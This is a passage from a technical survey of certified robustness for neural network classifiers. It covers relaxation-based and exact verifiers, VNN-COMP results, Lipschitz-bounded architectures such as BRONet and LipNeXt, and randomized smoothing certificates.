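None of these methods can do better than the linear program if they start from the same l and u. Salman and colleagues proved this limit, which they call the convex barrier, for every method that relaxes one neuron at a time. The best such methods can achieve on the example is −0.15, whatever slopes or solver they use. In their experiments, as Li and colleagues summarise them, the radius that linear programming could certify was usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one found by exact verification. The gap is more extreme for the toy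 network, where IBP certifies only radii below 0.6 and linear programming only radii below 0.7, even though the margin is positive for every x and so no adversarial example exists at any radius.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Adding inequalities that involve more than one neuron can overcome the barrier. In the example, a − 2b ≤ 0.5 holds for every x, but the false solution of the linear program, a = 0.75 and b = 0, violates it. Adding this inequality raises the lower bound to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is exact. Neither triangle implies the inequality, because each describes only its own neuron.

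k-ReLU and PRIMA search for such joint constraints within small groups of neurons. A related approach looks at one neuron but treats its inputs separately. Take z = ReLU(x + y), with x and y both between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation sees only the sum, which runs from −2 to 2, and at x = 1, y = −1 it allows z to be as large as 1. The inequalities z ≤ x + 1 and z ≤ y + 1 are also valid, and the second forces z to its true value of 0 at that point.

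A complete joint description of several neurons can require exponentially many inequalities, so practical methods keep only some and lose precision when they leave out one that matters. According to Li and colleagues, multi-neuron methods with good selection rules can prove reasonable robustness for CIFAR-10 networks of around 100,000 neurons, using less computation than complete verifiers need.

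Semidefinite programming writes each ReLU exactly, as z ≥ 0, z ≥ p and z² = zp, where the last equation makes z either 0 or p. It then collects the products of all pairs of variables in a matrix. If the entries come from actual values of the variables, the matrix has rank one, meaning that each row is a multiple of a single row. That condition is hard to enforce, so the method requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Any condition that is linear in the entries, including z² = zp, can then be part of a convex problem.

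On the example, this relaxation gives the same bound as linear programming, −0.15. It allows x = 0.5, a = 0.75 and b = 0 with a matrix whose entry for x² is 1 and whose entries for ax and a² are both 0.75. These entries satisfy a² = ax and x² ≤ 1, even though the true value of x² is 0.25 when x = 0.5. On larger networks the matrix also links pairs of neurons, which usually makes the method tighter than linear programming.

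### Branch and bound

Exact verifiers remove the error by dividing the problem. The standard procedure is branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with one of the methods above, and an upper bound from any concrete input, such as the result of an attack.
2. Stop if the lower bound is positive, because the input is safe, or if the upper bound is zero or negative, because the attack has succeeded.
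3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one where its pre-activation is negative and one where it is not. The neuron is linear in each.
4. Treat each subproblem in the same way, and discard those with a positive lower bound.

If the procedure fixes every neuron in some branch, the network is linear there, and a linear program gives the exact minimum. The search therefore always ends with an answer, at least in exact arithmetic, though it may need exponentially many branches.

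In the example, suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron, at x = 0. When x is negative, a is 0, the second neuron is stable and the margin is 0.6. When x is between 0 and 1, a equals x, so only the second neuron needs a triangle. The linear program minimises 0.6 − x + 2b, and the minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5. One split recovers the exact answer, even though the second neuron remains unstable when x is between 0 and 1. IBP would still return −0.4 on that branch, so the search also needs a reasonably tight bound.

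Fast linear bounds need some care here. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out, simply fixing a neuron's mode may not tighten them, because they treat each neuron separately and do not carry the condition that defines the branch. Splitting the example on the second neuron instead, at x = 0.5, shows the effect:

| Information used in the bound | Branch x ≤ 0.5 | Branch x ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second neuron's mode only | −0.4 | −2.4 |
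| Mode and branch condition | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| The same, with the first neuron's range recomputed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bound in the first row still covers all x from −1 to 1, including values outside the branch. Both results are worse than the −0.15 obtained without splitting. β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β. For the branch x ≤ 0.5, it adds β(x − 0.5) to the linear bound 0.1 − 0.5x. This term is never positive inside the branch, so the bound stays valid there. Setting β to 0.5 cancels x and leaves a bound of −0.15. The verifier optimises the multipliers together with the slopes.

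The last row requires the verifier to use the branch condition on other neurons as well. If x is at most 0.5, the first neuron's pre-activation runs only from −1 to 0.5, which gives it a smaller triangle. If x is at least 0.5, the first neuron is stable. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this on a large scale. It uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region and tighten the ranges of inner neurons, and it runs on graphics processors without an external solver. Its developers added it to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines optimised slopes, split multipliers and branch and bound. They report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half on a task about the stability of neural controllers, in a tool description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

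α,β-CROWN also uses joint constraints like a − 2b ≤ 0.5, which optimisation researchers call cutting planes. One of its components, GCP-CROWN, takes them from a general-purpose solver, and another, BICCOS, infers them from branches that the search has already settled. NeuralSAT, a competing verifier, borrows a similar idea from logic solvers and learns from each contradiction which combinations of neuron modes it can skip later.

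#### Choosing the next split

The choice of which neuron to split strongly affects the length of the search, particularly near the top of the tree, where a poor split duplicates work in every branch below it. The simplest rules score each neuron with a quick estimate. Filtered Smart Branching, the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses such an estimate to make a shortlist, then simulates splitting each candidate and recomputes the bounds.

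In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the simulation to two successive splits, but used it only near the top of the tree because it takes a lot of computation. One of their scoring rules counts the neurons that become stable in each branch and gives higher scores to balanced splits. The score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are the counts for the two branches, so a five-five division scores about 2.3 and a nine-one division about 0.8. In tests with α,β-CROWN and with Marabou, a verifier based on logic solving, lookahead solved up to 57% more instances.

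If a neuron is stable in the same mode in both branches of a simulated split, the verifier can also fix it in that mode for the whole problem. Davis and colleagues did this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter neuron ranges can produce looser final bounds. This happens because a rule picks a slope of 0 or 1 based on the neuron's range, and a small change in that range can switch the choice to a slope that gives a looser bound on the margin.

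Some tools split the input region instead of the neurons, which works well when a network has only a few inputs. This is infeasible for images, because halving the range of each value in a 3,072-value image just once would create 2^3072 pieces.

#### General-purpose solvers

Earlier exact methods hand the search to existing software. A mixed-integer linear program adds a variable d to each unstable neuron, restricts d to 0 or 1, and requires

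z ≥ 0,  z ≥ p,  z ≤ ud,  z ≤ p − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces z to 0, and setting d = 1 forces z to p, so the description is exact. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities reduce to the triangle relaxation. In the example, the solver therefore starts from the same −0.15. It then branches on d, much as a specialised verifier branches on neurons. Li and colleagues found this approach feasible for medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks after certified training, but networks trained normally or adversarially were still hard to verify this way, even on MNIST.

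SMT solvers handle only hundreds of neurons. The extended simplex method first solves the linear part of the problem and then finds neurons whose values violate the ReLU constraint. It repairs these values where possible and splits the problem into cases only where a repair fails.

### Limits from complexity theory

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that shows why exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The benchmark translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into questions about small ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

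A simple translation uses one network input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier that decided every such question quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly, which would imply P = NP. The problem is also in NP, because one linear program can confirm that an adversarial example exists, given the mode of every neuron at that example.

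The difficulty remains even if a smaller certified radius is acceptable. A polynomial-time method that always certified even 1% of the true radius would have the same consequence, by the earlier theorem on approximate verification.

These are worst-case results, and individual instances can be easy. Manino's benchmark contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four verifiers decided all of them correctly within the time limit.

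### The networks that exact tools can handle

Progress has been clearest on small networks since Li and colleagues gave their limits of about 100,000 neurons with certified training and 10,000 without. Verifiers originally took between seconds and days to check each property of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property.

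For image classifiers, the best recent evidence comes from six convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a current certified training method. He ran α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, on 10,000 test images per network and allowed 1,000 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues give the results, all for ℓ∞ perturbations:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
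|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, using about 35 days of computation on them in total. These time-outs matter most at the radius of 2/255, where the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but its undecided share is almost eight points higher. If time-outs are the only undecided cases, the standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's between 60.28% and 74.61%, so either could be more robust.

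The competition included 60 images from these networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. The average time limit was six minutes. α,β-CROWN proved 27 safe and found adversarial examples for 11. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, proved 22 safe, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool, 6. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, ran an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching. It also found adversarial examples for 11 images but proved none safe, so every proof on this set depended on more than optimised linear bounds. Branching added little on a malware-detection benchmark where linear bounds were already tight. SuperSimple proved 120 properties there and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

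Verifiers can handle larger networks when the networks are trained to suit them. α,β-CROWN was tested on two residual networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. It proved 127 of 200 images safe and found adversarial examples for another 33, within 100 seconds per image. The count leaves out the easiest cases, because the benchmark's designers had removed images that plain CROWN could prove safe. The networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and were trained using CROWN bounds. Li and colleagues had written that linear relaxation could not certify useful robustness beyond ten layers, which evidently no longer holds for networks trained this way.

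The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because the properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and changing one pixel may leave most neurons stable.

Transformers are harder to verify than other networks of similar size. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 CIFAR-10 images safe at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the designers had already removed the images on which attacks succeeded, so ACT's claim has not really been tested. ACT gave wrong answers on ten instances elsewhere in the competition.

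Networks without certified training are still hard to verify at much smaller sizes. One benchmark uses nine image classifiers, each with seven layers of 250 neurons (1,750 in total). Three had ordinary training, and six were trained with methods meant to ease verification. The time limit averaged 30 seconds. The two best tools found adversarial examples for 127 of the 180 instances and proved 25 safe. This left 28 undecided, more than half of the 53 instances for which no adversarial example was found.

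## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

Designers can build a network so that proving its robustness takes almost no computation, rather than searching for a proof after the network is finished. If they know in advance how fast the class scores can change as the input changes, they can compute the certified radius from one forward pass. Design and training take more work, because every layer must obey a limit on how much it amplifies a change, and the network has to stay accurate under that limit.

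### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an input x. F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L·‖δ‖₂

for every input x and every perturbation δ. An attacker can close the margin between the predicted class and a rival by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both, but the two changes share one budget. If the first falls by a and the second rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖₂)². The sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore cannot change while

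‖δ‖₂ < margin / (L√2),

where the margin is the one over the runner-up class.

An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε if the network scores the correct class above every other class by a margin greater than L√2·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. With L = 1, a margin of 0.4 gives a certified radius of 0.4/1.414 = 0.283. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. A margin of 0.4 is easily enough for the first radius and barely enough for the second, but the third requires a margin of about 0.6.

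### Why ordinary networks get tiny radii

Any feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers is a substitute that takes much less compute. The constant of a weight matrix W is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

The small network from the previous section, f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), shows how much this loses. Its first layer copies x to two neurons, which stretches changes by √2. Its output weights, −1 and 2, can stretch them by √5. The product is √10, or about 3.16, although f never changes faster than x does. At x = 0 the product certifies a radius of 0.6/3.16 = 0.19, while the true constant of 1 certifies 0.6. (There is no √2 here because f is already a difference of two scores.)

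A deep network's Lipschitz constant equals the product of its layers' spectral norms only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, on output, with the direction the next layer stretches most. That rarely happens, yet the product grows exponentially with depth. Twenty layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give a bound of about one million, so even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

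A better estimate of L would not give an ordinary network a useful certificate, because L itself is large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a conventional image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. It drops by roughly 146 per unit of distance, so L must be at least 100. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

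Designers keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants from growing with depth by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. Scaling down the weights would achieve this, but a matrix whose largest stretch is 1 may shrink most other directions, and after many such layers the scores hardly vary with the input. Orthogonal matrices, for which WᵀW = I, avoid this shrinkage because they preserve the length of every vector.

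The activation function matters for the same reason. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but sets negative values to zero. Many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values, larger first. Because this only reorders the values, it preserves the vector's length. However, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

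### Three ways to control the weights

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint enters: the loss, the network or the optimiser.

Parseval networks, an early design, encourage orthogonal weight matrices by adding the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. The squared norm is the sum of the squared entries, so the penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. With the right step size, one gradient step on this term replaces each singular value s of W (its stretch along one direction) with s(3 − s²)/2. Repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But each training step also changes the weights to improve accuracy, which can move them away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrections between training steps. The weights therefore end up nearly orthogonal, with no strict guarantee that the Lipschitz constant L is 1.

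Most of the literature uses a parameterisation instead. The optimiser adjusts free weights θ, and the layer applies Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula that always returns a 1-Lipschitz matrix, usually an orthogonal one. An example is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t, which preserves lengths for any t. Training can use ordinary gradient descent, but every layer has to evaluate Φ and differentiate through it at every step. Convolutions add to this computation. Many methods apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and then make each matrix orthogonal. After training, one can usually compute Φ(θ) once and store it.

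The third approach uses an ordinary network and changes the optimiser. The weight matrices start out orthogonal, but an ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices. The optimiser therefore removes the part of the gradient that points off the set, then moves along the set rather than in a straight line, for instance by multiplying W by the exponential of a small matrix of the form A − Aᵀ. In the 2 × 2 case, training can change the angle of the rotation but cannot make the matrix stretch its input. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels, so a network trained this way needs another way to combine neighbouring pixels.

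### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy gives valid certificates with radii close to zero. An ordinary network can enlarge its margins by scaling up all its scores, but a fixed Lipschitz constant prevents this, so the training loss has to reward large margins directly.

The simplest such loss is the hinge loss, max(0, L√2·ε − margin). For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, it is positive until an image's margin reaches 0.2 and zero after that. A smoother version subtracts an offset, typically L√2·ε, from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature before applying the usual cross-entropy loss. Raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. GloRo instead adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus L√2·ε. The network certifies an input exactly when the artificial class does not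 win, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification.

Some losses reward larger margins without limit. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a network with a small L cannot give every image a large margin and should stop using capacity on images that are already safe. Their loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature. The factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, replacing plain cross-entropy with this loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

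### ℓ∞-distance networks

An ℓ2 certificate gives little protection against ℓ∞ attacks, because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 norm four times the largest radius usually certified.

The same design works badly in the ℓ∞ norm. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in that norm if the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most 1. For example, a neuron that detects whether any of d black-or-white pixels is on has to spread its total weight of 1 over all d pixels, so a single pixel changes its output by only 1/d.

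Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved a general version covering every non-constant yes-or-no rule that depends only on how many of the d inputs are on, such as "any", "all" or "most". For each rule, they constructed a dataset on which no network of this standard kind can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although another 1-Lipschitz function certifies 1/2. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the limit is 0.0006.

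A maximum avoids the problem, because one pixel can then move the output by the full amount. An earlier paper from the same group, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, had already built networks on this principle. Each neuron computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest absolute difference between an input value and the corresponding stored value, plus a constant. If no input value moves by more than ε, none of the differences does, and neither does the largest of them. Every layer is thus 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and needs no separate activation function. The certified radius is margin/2, since in this norm one score can fall by the full ε while another rises by ε. A radius of 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, or 0.063.

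These networks are hard to train because only one input value determines each neuron's output, so the gradient is zero for all the others. The first version was trained with a smoother ℓp distance, with p raised gradually from 8 to 1,000, where it is almost the ℓ∞ distance. But smoothed layers are not 1-Lipschitz. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 568, so a large margin early in training guaranteed very little robustness.

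In a follow-up, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that only 1.62% of training images reached the margin set by the hinge loss. They relied on cross-entropy while p was small and shifted to a hinge loss as p grew. Without changing the architecture, they raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%, the record on Li and colleagues' leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of 54.30%.

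The design suits large radii better than small ones. At 2/255 it certified 54.12% of images, while α,β-CROWN later certified 66.04% on Kaulen's standard convolutional network. At 8/255 the design certified 40.06%, compared with 35.49% for α,β-CROWN.

### BRONet and LipNeXt

Two recent ℓ2 designs show how far orthogonal layers have come. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, uses a parameterisation. From a free matrix V with more rows than columns, it computes

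W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves vectors at right angles to that space alone. A reflection of this kind preserves length, and the formula is exact, whereas some earlier methods truncate an infinite series. The CIFAR-10 network has a first convolution with a penalised norm, 12 orthogonal convolutions with 512 channels each, a downsampling stage and 8 dense layers, with MaxMin activations throughout.

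LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the optimiser to keep its weight matrices orthogonal and has no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the resulting channels by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and multiplies by the inverse of that matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts by proving that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

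When the update is small, the optimiser saves time by approximating the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series. It corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. On eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt was faster partly because it can run in 16-bit arithmetic.

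The CIFAR-10 results, with radii in ℓ2, are as follows. Some of the networks also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
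| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the networks are almost the same size. LipNeXt is barely ahead at the small radius and 3.4 points ahead at the large one. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size helped at 36/255 but hurt at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

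Neither paper gives a CIFAR-10 result at radius 1. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. They also tested LiResNet, an older network trained with a penalty on its layers' norms.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, version for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
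| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beats the better BRONet by only half a point of certified accuracy with 23 times as many parameters, though it did not use generated images. At radius 1, it leads LiResNet by 8.2 points, but LiResNet has about a fortieth of the parameters, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the design rather than the size. The two-billion-parameter network loses 16 points of clean accuracy when trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255.

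Hu and colleagues tested the effect of network size separately, on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 2,048 and then 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and 30.0%, though each doubling of the width quadruples the number of parameters. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, then levelled off at 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. When they varied depth and width together at a fixed one billion parameters, 32 layers did best, but all the networks scored between 28.6% and 30.0%. They describe the gains from size as non-saturating, which fits the results for width better than those for depth. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 percentage points.

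### Where the certificate loses precision

Even with L exactly 1, the certified radius can fall short of the true distance to the decision boundary. When the sign of a single 1-Lipschitz score decides between two classes, the score's absolute value is at most the distance to the boundary. The two are equal only if the score changes at the full rate of 1 along the whole shortest path. If an image lies at distance 1 but the score rises at only 0.6 per unit of distance, the certificate is 0.6, so at a radius of 0.8 the image counts as uncertified although it is safe. Brau and colleagues describe networks, called signed distance classifiers, whose score has a gradient of length 1, so that near the boundary its absolute value equals the distance. Orthogonal layers help bring the gradient's length closer to 1 but do not guarantee that it equals 1 for the whole network.

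Training causes a second loss, because margins stay small. Lai and colleagues support their claim of limited capacity with a theorem about a loss function that assigns 1 to a misclassified image and a fraction to a correctly classified one whose margin is below a target. With high probability, the average of this function over the training set is at least the network's error rate, minus a sampling term and a term that shrinks as L falls or the target rises. The theorem gives limited support because this lower bound never exceeds the error rate. For a network that is 80% accurate, it does not rule out large margins on every image the network gets right. Their measurements are better evidence, since no image had a margin above 2.0 even when they increased the reward for large margins.

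For ℓ∞ perturbations, limited capacity need not be the obstacle to certification, at least on the training data. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are more than 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, over three times the 16/255 needed to keep balls of radius 8/255 around them from overlapping. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance network with one hidden neuron per training image can certify every training image. But that network classifies by finding the nearest training image, so the proof gives no guarantee for new images, and the hard part is finding a network whose margins stay large on those.

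This approach does not yet cover attention layers, the core of transformers, because they are not Lipschitz. An attention layer multiplies the vectors of two tokens (patches, for an image) to compute how heavily to weight one for the other, then uses the weights to average the tokens. The input therefore affects both the weights and the values being averaged, and the layer's sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows, much as the slope of x² does. Pixel values are bounded, so some constant exists for real images, but it may be far too large to certify anything.

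Researchers have tried replacing the dot product in transformer attention with a squared distance or a scaled cosine similarity. The squared distance gives a Lipschitz bound that worsens with the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues consider such changes more useful for stabilising training than for certification, and they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

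## Guarantees from adding random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee to any classifier, including the transformers that Lipschitz-bounded designs cannot yet handle. The smoothed classifier runs the original network, called the base classifier, on noisy copies of the input and returns its most frequent answer. If one answer is much more frequent than the others, a small shift of the input cannot change the result.

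Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. Their proof relied on differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published statistic, and it certified a smaller radius than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

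### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian. Each colour value receives an independent random change with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the most frequent answer, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then answers A under every perturbation whose ℓ2 size is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 0.84 for 0.8 and 2.33 for 0.99, and it is −0.84 for 0.2 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. With the same σ, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the radius is 0.42.

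For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive the answer A.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return A with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

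The last step sets p_B to 1 minus the bound on p_A, as if every other vote went to one class. The resulting certificate is valid, but its radius can be much smaller than the theorem allows. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes and no other class gets more than 5%. Ignoring sampling error, the theorem allows a radius of 0.47 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure certifies only 0.13. If A gets 45% and the runner-up gets 10%, the theorem allows 0.29, but the procedure abstains.

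### Why the formula holds

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot differ much. To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues consider every base classifier that gives A at least a share p_A of the votes at x and look for the one that gives A the fewest votes at x + δ.

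According to *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), this least robust classifier answers A at points that are likely under the noise around x but unlikely under the noise around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart, proves that no other classifier does worse. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of votes for A after the attack is

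Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary lies 1.16 from x. A perturbation of size 0.5 straight toward the boundary lowers the share of noisy copies classified as A from 99% to 91%, and one of size 1 lowers it to 63%. At 1.16 the share reaches 50% and the answer can change.

Because this worst-case classifier exists, no proof that uses only the vote shares can certify a radius larger than R. The certificate is exact for a linear base classifier, but a neural network's boundary is curved, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond R.

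### The limit set by sampling

No perturbation of any size fools the toy network of the earlier sections, so every noisy copy of an input gets the same answer. Smoothing still certifies only a finite radius, because 100,000 identical answers do not prove that p_A is 1. If α is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of copies, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.8. The radius therefore cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at σ = 0.5, however robust the network is.

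| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest certifiable radius at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

This limit can make certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. They certified 34.8% of images at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0. With these settings, no radius above 1.6 could be certified, so the result at 2.0 is not evidence that the classifier is fragile there.

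Increasing σ raises the limit on the certified radius but hides more of the image. A σ of 0.5 is half the range from the darkest to the brightest value, and on a CIFAR-10 image this noise has a typical ℓ2 size of 28, far more than any radius it certifies. When Sun and colleagues raised σ to 1, the ImageNet classifier certified 24.0% of images at a radius of 2.0, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74.4% to 56.0%. Published tables often report the result from the best σ for each radius, so one row can combine several classifiers, none of which achieves all the figures.

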